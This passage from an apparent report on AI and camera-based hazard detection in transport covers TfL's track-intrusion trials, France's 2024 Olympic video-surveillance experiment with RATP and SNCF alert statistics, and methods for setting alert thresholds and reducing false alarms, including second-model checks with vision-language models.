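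The two organisations were considering camera software that could detect people and objects on the track. It would have to distinguish hazards from arriving trains and avoid false alarms that disrupted a frequent service. Control-room staff could already stop trains near a station by pressing a button within arm's reach. Checking the camera first would prevent some unnecessary stops, but even a few seconds' delay might be too long if someone was on the track.

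A trial was under way by March 2022, according to Keolis' *Artificial intelligence improves safety along the railway of the Docklands Light Railway* (2022). The software used visual recognition to find objects on the rails while ignoring trains, and alerted the control centre if staff might need to act. Vickers reported in *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) that the technology was still on trial at Custom House station in January 2025.

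The following month, TfL's *Rail Customer Safety Update* (2025) described the Custom House trial as successful and announced plans for a similar system at Pudding Mill Lane, another DLR station. It also described camera-based detection as "proven" at Willesden Green. That was too strong, because the Willesden Green review gives no detection rate for people on the track, and TfL had staged its track tests while the station was closed. TfL acknowledged that it needed more tests elsewhere and a robust way for staff to respond before it could expand the technology.

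The issue became more urgent after Brian Mitchell fell from platform 13 at Stratford station, where trains terminate, and a train hit him. In December 2025, a coroner raised concern that Stratford still had no technology to detect people on the track. TfL's *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), its reply that February, identifies two signs that staff might have noticed: he had been sitting on the platform for a long time, and his bag was still there after he fell.

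The Willesden Green software looked for both signs. Most alerts about a bench or a bag will concern someone in no danger, but in this case either one might have prompted a supervisor to look at the camera. The supervisor also might not have responded, since staff there acknowledged barely a third of safeguarding alerts.

In December 2025, TfL began testing software on existing cameras at West Ruislip, East Acton and Mile End stations on the Central line. The first phase is a "shadow trial", in which staff do not respond to the alerts while TfL works to reduce false ones. This should spare staff the early errors that supervisors at Willesden Green had to deal with. An operational trial will follow once TfL is confident in the system. TfL has also planned trials on the Piccadilly line and the DLR, and some of the trials will use sensors as well as cameras.

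As of February 2026, the Custom House system was in place and, according to TfL, was identifying people in the track area so that the control team could respond quickly. TfL gave no figures for false alarms, misses or response times at Custom House or in the new shadow trial. Misses will be especially hard to measure because falls are rare at any one place. Only two people fell from the Stratford platform in seven years, so a trial at three stations could last for months without a real fall. TfL could use staged falls to measure a detection rate, but only if it counts the ones the software misses.

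## France's 2024 trial of AI video surveillance on public transport

In France, the law set the limits on AI video surveillance, whereas TfL chose what its software should look for at Willesden Green after consulting staff and specialists. Ahead of the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris, the French Parliament allowed machine-learning software to analyse live pictures from security cameras, but only as an experiment until 31 March 2025.

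RATP, SNCF, the Paris police and the town of Cannes used the software. The law required an evaluation, which the Comité d'évaluation completed in January 2025. Its independent members included members of parliament and specialists in technology, data protection and civil liberties, but RATP, SNCF and other users also had seats. Both groups approved the findings on technical performance. The users supplied the figures for those findings, and each chose its own measures.

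### What the 2023 law allowed

The law of 19 May 2023 restricted the software to protecting sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could run in and around the venues and in the stations and vehicles that served them. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise its use for each event and could do so for no more than a month at a time, so a transport company could not leave the software running all year.

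A decree that August listed the eight kinds of event that the software could flag:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle moving against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometric data. It also limited the software to flagging events, so that a person always decided what to do next. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld these provisions in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), with reservations about how the authorities should interpret them. One reservation requires the prefect to withdraw an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

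RATP and SNCF both chose four of the eight event types: intrusion into a forbidden area, abandoned objects, crowd density and crowd movement. The interior ministry bought the software centrally, and both companies had to use the same product, from the French firm Wintics. Wintics had trained its models on short video clips. Staff then drew a detection zone on each camera's image and set fixed limits, such as the number of people per square metre. The ministry had ruled out software that keeps learning while in use, so during the trial staff could adjust the settings but could not train the model to recognise the furniture in a particular station.

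Only the police and Cannes tried using the software to detect falls and fires, and it did very badly. It mistook car lights and illuminated signs for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person lying down. Only Cannes used it to look for guns, and at first it raised alarms when people held out an arm or scratched their nose.

### Two ways of handling an alert

RATP has more than 14,000 cameras in its stations, and the software analysed up to 300 of them at once. Its screening team worked in a separate room because the security control room had no space for the extra screens. The team looked at neighbouring cameras for a second angle, and if they were still unsure, two people checked the alert together.

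On the 20 days of the Olympics when RATP used the software, it raised 2,085 alerts, or about 104 a day. The team passed only 14 of them to the control room, fewer than one a day. The Comité d'évaluation compares those 14 with a total of 1,569 alerts, but that total leaves out 516 false alarms that the team also had to check.

SNCF sent the alerts to eight of its existing video operators, all volunteers. Each alert appeared in the video system they already used and showed the camera, time and type of event. The operators could then look through any of the 11,000 cameras in stations around Paris, including those the software was not analysing, and call a security team themselves. SNCF needed no extra staff because the software raised only 1,552 alerts in 56 days, or about 28 a day.

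SNCF's method avoids a telephone call and leaves the decision with someone who knows the stations. RATP's method reduces interruptions to the control room, but it needs a dedicated team and is safe only if that team rarely dismisses a real danger. The evaluation does not report anyone rechecking the alerts the team dismissed. RATP reportedly halved the time between an alert and its staff's response, but the evaluation gives neither the times nor what RATP compared them with. SNCF has no equivalent figure, so the trial cannot show which method was faster.

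SNCF also had no operators on shift between 2:00 and 6:30 in the morning. Most intrusions onto the tracks happen at night, so nobody was there to receive the software's alerts for part of the period when it might have been most useful.

### Results by type of event

The table gives RATP's results for the Olympics and SNCF's for all six of the events at which it used the software operationally.

| Company | Type of event | Alerts | False alarms | Precision |
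|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 79% |
| RATP | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 88% |
| RATP | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 22% |
| SNCF | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 74% |
| SNCF | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 33% |

Both companies found that about three in four intrusion alerts were correct and most abandoned-object alerts were wrong. These figures include repeat alerts for the same incident. RATP set the software to wait only 30 seconds before repeating an alert from the same camera, so one person who stayed in a forbidden area, or one bench that the software misclassified as a suitcase, could trigger many alerts.

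SNCF also reported that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but its other figures give a maximum of 78%. During the Games, 102 alerts for abandoned objects and five for crowd density were correct. Adding all 660 correct intrusion alerts from the six events brings the total to 767. The true share was probably lower than 78%, since some of those 660 must have come from the other five events.

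Precision is also a poor measure of how useful the alerts were, because the companies' statistics can count operational false positives, such as an alert about an authorised worker on the tracks, as correct detections. During the Olympics, RATP considered only 11 of its 1,222 correct intrusion alerts and one of its 305 correct crowd-density alerts operationally relevant.

SNCF classed an object as relevant if something could be hidden inside it, such as a suitcase or an opaque rubbish bag, or if it was dangerous in itself, such as a gas cylinder. Brooms and open buckets were therefore irrelevant. This rule excluded the 81 correct alerts for cleaning equipment during the Olympics, leaving 21 relevant alerts out of 270.

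RATP considered two of the 193 abandoned-object alerts relevant, about 1%, compared with 0.7% of intrusion alerts. Two cases are too few to show that either kind was more useful, but they do show that a detector with much higher precision does not necessarily produce a higher share of alerts worth acting on.

Very few alerts led anyone to go to the scene. SNCF counted seven such interventions in the whole trial, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. In one case, the software detected a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was willing to crawl under a locomotive. SNCF said an accident there could have disrupted trains to London for hours. One such case could justify many needless checks, particularly if each takes an operator only a few seconds.

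RATP claimed 62 interventions, but the Comité d'évaluation says the team passed 62 cases to the control room, only some of which led to an intervention. If the 62 include the 14 from the Olympics and seven from the Paralympics, the other 41 came from shorter events such as concerts. This would support the committee's view that the software was less useful during the Games than at ordinary events because so many police officers, security staff and volunteers were present. RATP gave the same reason for why so few correct alerts needed a response.

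SNCF chose stations with enough staff to respond to alerts but too few to watch everything. It left out those near the Stade de France, where there were plenty of officers, and those where nobody could have arrived in time to help. Its results therefore come from the stations where the software was most likely to be useful.

### Why the software made mistakes

To detect an intrusion, the software has to find a person and determine whether they are inside a zone. Detecting an abandoned object is harder, because the software also has to recognise that the object is a bag, that it does not belong there and that its owner has gone.

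SNCF attributed 94 of its 168 false alarms for abandoned objects to station furniture and 35 to the surroundings, such as reflections, puddles and changes in the light. In other cases, the software failed to detect an owner who was in the picture, for example because they were sitting down, partly hidden by their luggage or wearing clothes close in colour to the floor. More seriously, the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

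Intrusion alerts had the perspective problem described earlier, in which someone standing on a platform appears to be over the track. At SNCF, the software also had difficulty detecting where a train ended, so it reported passengers getting on and off as people on the tracks. Shadows and reflections caused other errors. Results were generally better in corridors than in open spaces, perhaps because of where the cameras were.

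Short preparation made these errors more common. RATP had ten days to adjust the settings before the Olympics, and SNCF spent nearly two weeks on this before its first events. Staff set up the cameras in fine weather, but heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, and they had to switch some cameras off for a time. At the Gare du Nord, the software also reported furniture added since the set-up as luggage.

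Operators could not pause a camera that kept raising the same false alarm. Nor could they redraw its zone themselves, because an interior ministry official had to be present for any change to the zones. A bench that appeared in the wrong place could therefore keep triggering alerts that everyone knew were false. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that operators should have been able to pause the analysis on a camera for a set time. That would have helped, though the M62 trial showed that staff can forget to switch alerts back on.

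As SNCF gained experience with the software, the share of detections that were false fell from 66% during its 23 days of preparation to about 42% in operational use. The models had hardly changed, because Wintics could install only some of its improvements in time for the Olympics. The drop must have come mostly from better settings and zones, although a different mix of cameras and events may also have contributed.

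### Thresholds that left almost nothing to judge

Staff often chose crowd-detection settings that would produce few alerts. A typical setting triggered an alert when more than ten people were packed at over five per square metre, which is close to a crush. Cannes received no density alerts during its film festival. SNCF monitored density on 50 camera feeds during the Olympics and received five alerts, all correct.

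All five of SNCF's alerts were correct, a precision of 100%, but a sample this small is also compatible with a long-run precision of only about 50%. It is also impossible to tell from these alerts how many dangerous crowds the software missed. RATP received 346 density alerts over the same Games, probably because its limits were lower or its stations fuller, but found only one of them relevant. Staff were already at most of the crowded places, such as station exits near the venues, and would probably have noticed a serious crush without the software.

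Crowd movement is even harder to judge. RATP's high speed setting produced only one alert before the Olympics, at a Taylor Swift concert, and none during them. SNCF analysed 100 camera feeds for crowd movement during the Olympics and got no alerts. It reported only two detections in the whole trial. One example it supplied was a false alarm. The software could mistake people walking calmly in the same direction for a fleeing crowd.

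The evaluation nevertheless lists crowd movement among the uses with broadly satisfactory performance, then describes its results as uncertain a page or two later. The second description is right, because a detector with a threshold so high that it sends no alerts can't produce false alarms, and the lack of alerts proves nothing unless someone knows whether a dangerous movement took place.

SNCF looked for missed detections by searching the incidents reported to its command post, and found none that the software should have detected. That is mildly reassuring, but the search could find only incidents that a person had noticed and reported, so it would not have included an intruder on the tracks whom neither staff nor the software detected.

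A small example from the Paralympics shows that a better check was possible. At a rowing venue east of Paris, the police software detected two police patrols entering a forbidden area. The Comité d'évaluation asked whether any other patrols had been there that day, and the police confirmed that there had been only two. The sample is tiny, but the number of real entries was established independently of the alerts. RATP and SNCF could have done the same with maintenance workers, whose visits to the tracks they presumably record. The trial produced no reliable detection rate for any type of event, including intrusion.

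### Whether to mark the suspected object

Alerts gave operators the camera and the type of event, but did not show where in the picture the software had detected it. Wintics' software could display the location during setup, but not in operational use. After an abandoned-object alert in a busy concourse, an operator had to find the bag in the picture without help.

RATP would have liked the software to mark the object that triggered an alert, which would save time and could show why a false alarm had happened. If a box appeared around a puddle, for example, the operator could dismiss the alert at once, and whoever adjusted the settings would know what to fix. SNCF did not want marks because it preferred its operators to analyse the picture themselves, without the software influencing them. The police in Cannes also stressed that officers should search the picture actively.

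The experiments described earlier partly support both companies. In the surveillance-video study by Rogowitz and colleagues, marks led people to report more false events at first, as SNCF feared, but practice removed most of the harm. The breast X-ray research suggests that marks can also lead people to stop searching too soon.

Leaving out the mark also has a drawback. SNCF's own operators reported that they could not always easily find what had caused an alert. An operator who cannot find a small bag may decide that a correct alert was false, and it would then count as a software error. The M25 had a similar problem, since a driver could leave before the operator had turned the camera. The trial did not compare operators with and without marks, so it did not settle the dispute.

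### What the operators thought

Almost all the staff whom the Comité d'évaluation met at RATP and SNCF wanted to keep the software. In an SNCF survey, five of six video operators favoured continuing the trial. One operator told the committee that the false alarms did not bother him because he always understood the reason for them. Opinions of the abandoned-object alerts were more mixed.

This is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm, because SNCF's operators had volunteered, the trial lasted weeks and there were few alerts to answer. The evaluation also did not measure whether staff became slower or less careful as false alarms accumulated. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a measurement, because people can be content with a system while checking its alerts less thoroughly.

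There were far more alerts in Cannes, where software from a different company raised 37,194 alarms on 17 cameras during the 13-day film festival. That is about one every 30 seconds, day and night, for a single police officer on each shift. Officers processed 25,639 of them and left the other 31% untouched. None of the alarms they processed required anyone to go to the scene.

The officers called the system discouraging. There were too many alarms for anyone to keep up with, which is enough to explain why some went untouched, though the officers may well have developed alarm fatigue too. For later events, the town raised the thresholds and chose its cameras more carefully. Staff called the reduction in alerts decisive and became much more positive about the system, although it still made many errors.

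### Parliament's verdict and the law since 2025

The evaluation committee recommended neither ending the trial nor making it permanent, because it considered that a political choice. The following month, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) told the Senate's law committee in their *Rapport d'information* that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either course. They recommended extending the experiment, with more freedom for users to choose and adjust the software, better training and a clearer method of evaluation.

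The two senators also argued that the small number of interventions should not be the only measure of success, because an alert can help even if the operator only checks the camera. That is reasonable, since a quick check can rule out a danger. But it makes the missing data more important, because Parliament cannot judge whether those checks were worthwhile without knowing how many dangers the software found that staff would have overlooked, and how many it missed.

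Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025, the Constitutional Council ruled that the amendment was not even indirectly linked to the original bill, according to a later submission to the court by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology. The ruling was procedural and did not concern the software's performance or its effect on privacy. The original authorisation had already expired on 31 March, so the ruling left the trial without a legal basis.

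The government tried again to extend the trial through a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. In *Amendement n° CL22*, Molac and Huwart (2025), two members of the National Assembly, proposed deleting the extension. They argued that AI had not proved effective in this field and that renewing the trial would make mass surveillance seem normal. Their amendment failed. The National Assembly adopted the final bill on 3 February 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026), and the Senate adopted it two days later.

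The text adopted by the Sénat extends the trial to 31 December 2027. Under that text, the software is still experimental in late 2026 and limited to major events. RATP's staff had asked for permanent authorisation at some locations, which the text does not grant. The text adds civil liberties and ethics to operators' training, and lets some municipal staff who are not police officers see the alerts, provided that a municipal police officer supervises them at all times.

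A committee with an independent chair must complete a new evaluation by 30 September 2027, and the text leaves the contents of that evaluation to a government decree. Unless the decree requires RATP and SNCF to look for missed events this time, they will do so only if they choose to.

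## Setting alert thresholds and reducing the number of alerts

In the French trial, the same software produced many crowd-density alerts for RATP and almost none for SNCF, probably in part because the two companies set different limits. Companies can use decision theory to choose such a limit by comparing the consequences of a false alarm with those of a miss, whether the detector is a learned model or a fixed rule.

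### When an alert is worth raising

Suppose the evidence at one moment gives a probability p that a hazard is present. If the system raises an alert, there is a 1 − p chance of a false alarm, which costs the time for a check and any disruption that follows. If the system stays silent, there is a chance p of a miss, which costs the harm that a timely alert would have prevented. Raising the alert has the lower expected cost when

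(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm < p × cost of a miss

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alert whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%. If the only possible response is to stop every train on the line, a miss might be only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

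The rule applies to the weakest alert, not to the average one. In the earlier example of 1,000 cameras, lowering the threshold from the highest setting to the middle one finds 2.6 more hazards a day and adds about 130 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless check. Lowering it again to the lowest setting finds only 1.4 more hazards a day and adds almost 1,300 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 900 times as bad. At the lowest setting, 1.3% of all alerts are true, but only about 0.1% of the alerts added by the last step are.

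A simpler approach is to cap the false alarm rate and maximise detection within that cap. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) does this for a learned system that recognises roadworks, using 406 videos and a limit of five false alarms an hour. A cap avoids having to put a number on the harm of a missed hazard, but it has to suit the scale of the system, since five false alarms an hour from each of 1,000 cameras would add up to 5,000 an hour.

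### How the threshold changes the response

The formula treats every alert as a separate decision. In practice, a false alarm can also make operators slower or less likely to answer later alerts, as the experiments on the cry-wolf effect showed. The number of hazards that lead to action therefore depends on the operators as well as the detector:

share of hazards acted on = detection rate × share of true alerts answered

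The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a real control room.

| Threshold | Detection rate | True alerts answered | Hazards acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 55% | 52% |
| Higher | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The detector with the lower threshold finds more hazards but protects fewer people. Its operators would have to respond to 76% of true alerts for it to protect as many people as the detector with the higher threshold.

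An experiment with similar detection rates had a similar result. In *Do we really need more stages?*, 60 students placed orders for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm helped them find faulty containers. They could not check an alert before deciding whether to act. One group's alarm had a low threshold, which gave 43% precision, and another's had a higher threshold, which gave 69%. These settings imply that the first alarm detected about 97% of the faults and the second about three-quarters. Even so, the students with the higher threshold left the fewest faults unrepaired of any group.

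The ability to check alerts could change that result. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, using alarms with a precision of 10% to 90%. At a precision of 50% or less, most participants left many alarms unanswered if they could not check them. They did this far less when they could look up the underlying data, even if that took extra effort. A heavier workload from other tasks also affected their responses. A motorway operator who can check an alert by turning a camera within seconds may therefore cope with a lower threshold than a train crew who can only check by stopping. This agrees with the Georgia Tech simulator experiments, in which operators could easily dismiss false alarms.

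To measure how the alert threshold affects operators' responses, a control room would need to record how often and how quickly operators answered true alerts at several thresholds. It would have to keep staffing, sounds and displays the same, because any of these can also change the response, as the audible alarm in the M25 trial seems to have done. It would also need to distinguish alerts that operators dismissed from alerts that cleared before anyone could look at them.

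Measuring a response rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 true alerts at each threshold. At five live-lane stops a day, as on the M25, collecting them would take about three weeks per threshold, and probably much longer if habits take months to form. For rarer hazards, staff would have to stage events. None of the six cases provides a curve of response rate against threshold.

### Calibrated probabilities

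The formula requires a probability, but the confidence score from a learned model often isn't one. A model may give detections a score of 0.9 when only a third of them are real. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that a hazard is present in 20% of the cases scored at 0.2. Fixed rules produce no probability, but engineers can estimate one from past alerts, for example by calculating how often stopped-vehicle alerts in each lane were correct.

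To check calibration, engineers collect cases with known outcomes, group them by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its cases that were real hazards. They can then fit a correction that adjusts raw scores to match the observed frequencies. Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 1 is a hazard and 0 is no hazard. A low Brier score alone does not prove calibration, particularly for rare hazards, because a model that always predicts a probability near zero will score well.

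The sample must include moments when the system was silent, because alerts alone can't be used to check probabilities below the threshold. Checking low probabilities also requires many cases. If five of 500 cases scored at 1% turn out to be real hazards, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

Calibration can fail when the base rate changes. Suppose a model is calibrated on test images, half of which contain a hazard, and gives one image a 90% probability of containing a hazard. The evidence in that image favours a hazard by nine to one. At a site where one image in 1,000 contains a hazard, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate and if hazards and harmless scenes at the site look like those in the test images.

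Weather and new cameras can change how scenes look. *CogRail* (2026), a paper on detecting railway intrusions, reports that changes in lighting or vegetation frequently cause false alarms in older vision methods. An overall calibration check can also hide differences between cameras. If hazards are present in 5% of alerts from half the cameras and 35% from the other half, a stated probability of 20% is correct on average but too high for every camera in the first half and too low for every camera in the second.

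Detectors can perform much worse at a new site. In a study of falls at home, *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) tested a hand-written rule and a learned model on thermal video. Both caught nearly every staged fall in the laboratory, but in an occupied room one raised 14.2 false alarms a day and the other 23.9.

One way to reduce the number of alerts is to keep updating what the system counts as normal. In *Zoom In, Reason Out*, Mao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compare each vehicle's movement on an expressway with its own recent movement and that of the vehicles around it. Their system performed worse with fixed thresholds than with updated ones. But a system that adapts to the surrounding traffic could miss a hazard if several vehicles stop together.

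### Waiting longer before alerting

Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm removes brief errors. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) tested a learned fire and smoke detector on 49 video clips. When one frame was enough to trigger an alarm, the detector raised alarms on all 24 clips with fire or smoke and on 13 of the 25 harmless ones. They then added filters for confidence, size and colour, and required a detection to persist over several frames. With these changes, the detector found 23 of the 24 real events and raised one false alarm.

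The wait was probably the main reason. On still images, the filters alone reduced the false alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but they also cut the detection rate from 89.7% to 53.6%. The video result is promising but comes from few clips. With one false alarm in 25, the long-run rate could be as high as about 20%.

Waiting does not help with persistent errors, such as a bench that a model misclassifies as a suitcase. It can also suppress the alert for a brief hazard, such as a wrong-way car that soon leaves the camera's view. Delaying an alert about a stopped car is dangerous. Extending the M25 radar's wait from 12 to 30 seconds would let a car approaching at 70 mph travel another 560 metres before the alert.

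### Masking zones and grouping repeats

Masking a zone removes all its alerts, so it works best where false alarms cluster. On the M25, switching off detection at the 11 worst marker posts would have removed 72% of the unexplained false alarms while leaving under 4% of the posts uncovered. Anyone who broke down there would have lost the radar's protection, so repairing or re-aiming the radar would be better if possible. Broad masks, such as those M25 operators used for roadworks, leave more drivers unprotected.

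Staff can limit a mask to certain times or types of event, as night-shift supervisors at Willesden Green asked TfL to do. If a mask expires automatically, staff don't have to remember to remove it.

Grouping repeats reduces the number of alerts without leaving any place unmonitored. Dumitru and Spînu's software suppresses a repeat for a set time only if the camera, type of event and subject all match, so two unknown people still produce two alarms. The roadworks recognition system prevents some repeats by using two thresholds. It starts reporting when the score reaches 0.7 and stops only when the score falls to 0.45, so a score that wavers around 0.7 does not start a new alert each time.

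Grouping alerts can hide a second incident at the same place. Mao and colleagues merge signals from different vehicle tracks if they are close in time and position, because tracking software often gives one vehicle several identities. This rule could also merge two vehicles that stop close together into one event. The alarms that operators left open in San Antonio could likewise have hidden a second incident.

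Repeated alerts can also indicate a fault, as with the Washington track circuit that repeatedly failed to detect trains. A grouped alert should therefore show how often the event has occurred, and the system should alert the operator again if the event becomes more serious.

### Ranking by severity

A useful ranking of alerts reflects both the probability of a hazard and the harm it could cause. A 5% chance of a person on the track deserves attention before a 90% chance of an abandoned bucket. The Washington Metro and Norfolk Southern both gave low ranks to warnings that required action.

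Ranking also fails if too many alerts are rated high priority. Emerson, which supplies industrial control systems, gives a typical target of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. In a student thesis on industrial alarms, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard's limit. An operator facing that many high-priority alarms would have to decide which of them to handle first.

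### Showing how likely an alert is to be true

A system can show whether a hazard is possible, probable or almost certain, instead of giving a single alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such "likelihood alarms" in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers for a signal, with help from a simulated alarm. The researchers concluded that likelihood information can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the benefit for detecting signals appeared when tracking was difficult.

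In a study of student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to an alarm, which makes it a likelihood alarm. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when tracking was hard. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the likelihood alarm because it was less sensitive, with a d′ of about 1.15 against 1.33 for the ordinary alarm.

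Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk got clearer results in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, in which 44 students did the chemical-plant task. About 30 of the 100 containers were faulty, and every system raised 68 alerts. The students knew the precision of each alert level but could not check individual alerts.

| Alarm system | Alerts answered | Estimated faults repaired | Estimated needless repairs |
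|---|---|---|---|
| One level (43% precision) | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Two levels | Red (88%): 16 of 16; yellow (29%): 12 of 52 | 18 | 10 |
| Three levels | Red (88%): 16 of 16; amber (50%): 12 of 18; yellow (18%): 1 of 34 | 20 | 9 |

The estimates in the last two columns assume that, within each level, students responded to true and false alerts at the same rate. The experiment found a clear reduction in needless repairs but no significant difference in missed faults. Students with three levels almost always ignored yellow, which would have included about six of the 30 faults. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that these students may have treated yellow as green, turning the three levels into a single alarm with a higher threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* tested that idea and found that an alarm with only the higher threshold produced fewer misses than any likelihood alarm.

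Likelihood alarms help operators choose which alerts to answer, but they can miss real hazards that are assigned the lowest likelihood level. These alarms also need calibrated probabilities. If rain makes "probable" alerts mostly false, operators will learn to ignore that label even in dry weather, when it is accurate.

### Combining sensors

A second sensor can remove false alarms that only the first sensor triggers. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test of an infrared motion sensor combined with an ultrasonic distance sensor.

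| Method | Intrusions detected, of 40 | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared sensor alone | 40 | 39 |
| Both sensors must agree | 34 | 0 |
| Weighted evidence from both | 38 | 0 |

Requiring both sensors to agree prevented 39 false triggers but caused six missed intrusions. By the threshold formula, that is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 6.5 times as bad as a false trigger, and missing a person on the track is certainly worse than that. The weighted method, which lets strong evidence from one sensor make up for weak evidence from the other, raises that limit to about 20. On a real railway, false triggers would greatly outnumber intrusions, so combining the sensors would be worthwhile even if misses were much worse than that. The test was small, and having no false triggers in 40 events does not mean there would be none in a year.

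If two sensors must agree before the system sends an alert, a fault in either one can block it. Sensors can also share a weakness. A second camera adds another angle, but both cameras may fail in fog, whereas a camera and a radar are less likely to fail together.

### A second model that checks the first

A second model can check alerts before they reach an operator. The first model runs continuously with a low threshold, and the second examines only the moments the first one flags. Since 2025, researchers have often used vision-language models for this check, which answer written questions about images or video.

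Checking alerts with a second model can work well if that model rarely rejects real hazards. In the 1,000-camera example, the lowest threshold gives 19.4 true alerts and 1,440 false alarms a day. A second check that keeps 95% of true alerts and rejects 95% of false ones would leave 18.4 true alerts and 72 false alarms. That is better than using the middle threshold alone, which gives 18 true alerts and 144 false alarms. But if the second check keeps only 60% of true alerts and rejects 98% of false ones, it leaves 11.6 true alerts and 29 false alarms. Precision rises to 29%, but the system misses more than eight of the day's 20 hazards.

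Running the larger model only on flagged moments also saves computing time. In *Cerberus*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that one vision-language model took 8.48 seconds to process ten frames, while a conventional detector took 0.43 seconds. A fast first filter could discard over half the frames in one dataset while keeping more than 95% of the abnormal ones. The larger model cannot recover abnormal frames that the filter discards, and it also makes errors. In one example, the vision-language model focused on a nearby car and a stop sign and missed a distant car driving the wrong way.

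Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by showing their model only the part of the picture where a vehicle had moved unusually. Their system found 34 of 36 events in expressway videos lasting two to six minutes, while the same vision-language model found only four when it processed the original videos. However, they selected the videos from incident reports and counted only detections during known events, so the results include no false alarm rate and can't show whether the method reduces needless alerts.

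Junca and Junca measured both false alarms and missed events, but for falls at home. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, to check short thermal videos that a simpler trigger had selected. The model classified none of 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life as a fall, but it recognised only four of the nine staged falls visible to the camera.

Much of the problem came from one sentence instructing the model not to count a person going out of view as a fall. Without it, the model recognised all nine falls and still raised no false alarms in ordinary life, but it also classified deliberate lying down as a fall. The sentence had worked like a high alert threshold. A similar instruction on a railway could cause the system to miss someone who drops below the platform edge and out of the camera's view.

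A new model version can also shift the threshold. In one laboratory test, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 69% of falls, while its predecessor recognised 80% with the same instructions. When the researchers repeated identical requests, the answers disagreed for 4% of the videos. An operator would therefore need to retest the system whenever the supplier changes the model.

Tests on wildfire camera images provide more evidence that these checks can hide hazards. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 112 images with smoke and 112 without. The models recognised 51% to 64% of the smoke images and gave false alarms on at most 2.4% of those without smoke. Adding a reference image raised detection to 55% to 74% and false alarms to at most 6%. In *SmokeBench* (2025), every model failed on small or early smoke, when an alert would be most useful.

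Changing the written instructions given to a model can involve the same trade-off as changing a threshold. In *Investigating Traffic Accident Detection Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), more elaborate instructions raised Gemini 1.5's precision on roadside images to 90% but notably reduced its detection rate.

A second model can also repeat the first one's false alarms. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines warnings about people being struck on construction sites. In 154 of 263 false alarms from a Qwen model, the model's internal signals correctly indicated that the person and the hazard were far apart, but its output was still "hazard". A second model that made a similar error on a railway could confirm a false alarm about a worker standing safely away from the track.

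High scores on a prepared test set do not show how well such a system would work in a control room. *ExpressMind* (2026) reports accuracy and detection rates above 90% for six types of expressway incident, but on its own dataset. The evidence in cybersecurity has a similar gap. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 119 records on filtering and grouping alerts, concludes that "algorithmic progress has outpaced operational validation". A convincing test for road and rail would keep every alert that the second model rejected and have people check a sample of them for real hazards.

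### Alarm limits from industry

Chemical plants and refineries have limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. According to Wilde Analysis' *EEMUA Publications*, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 are aligned with it. Reising and Montgomery (2005) list EEMUA 191's 1999 limits for normal operation in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* and add their own label for the range from two to five.

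| Average alarms per ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding |
| Over 10 | Very likely unacceptable |

The guide recommends no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 to define an "alarm flood" as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

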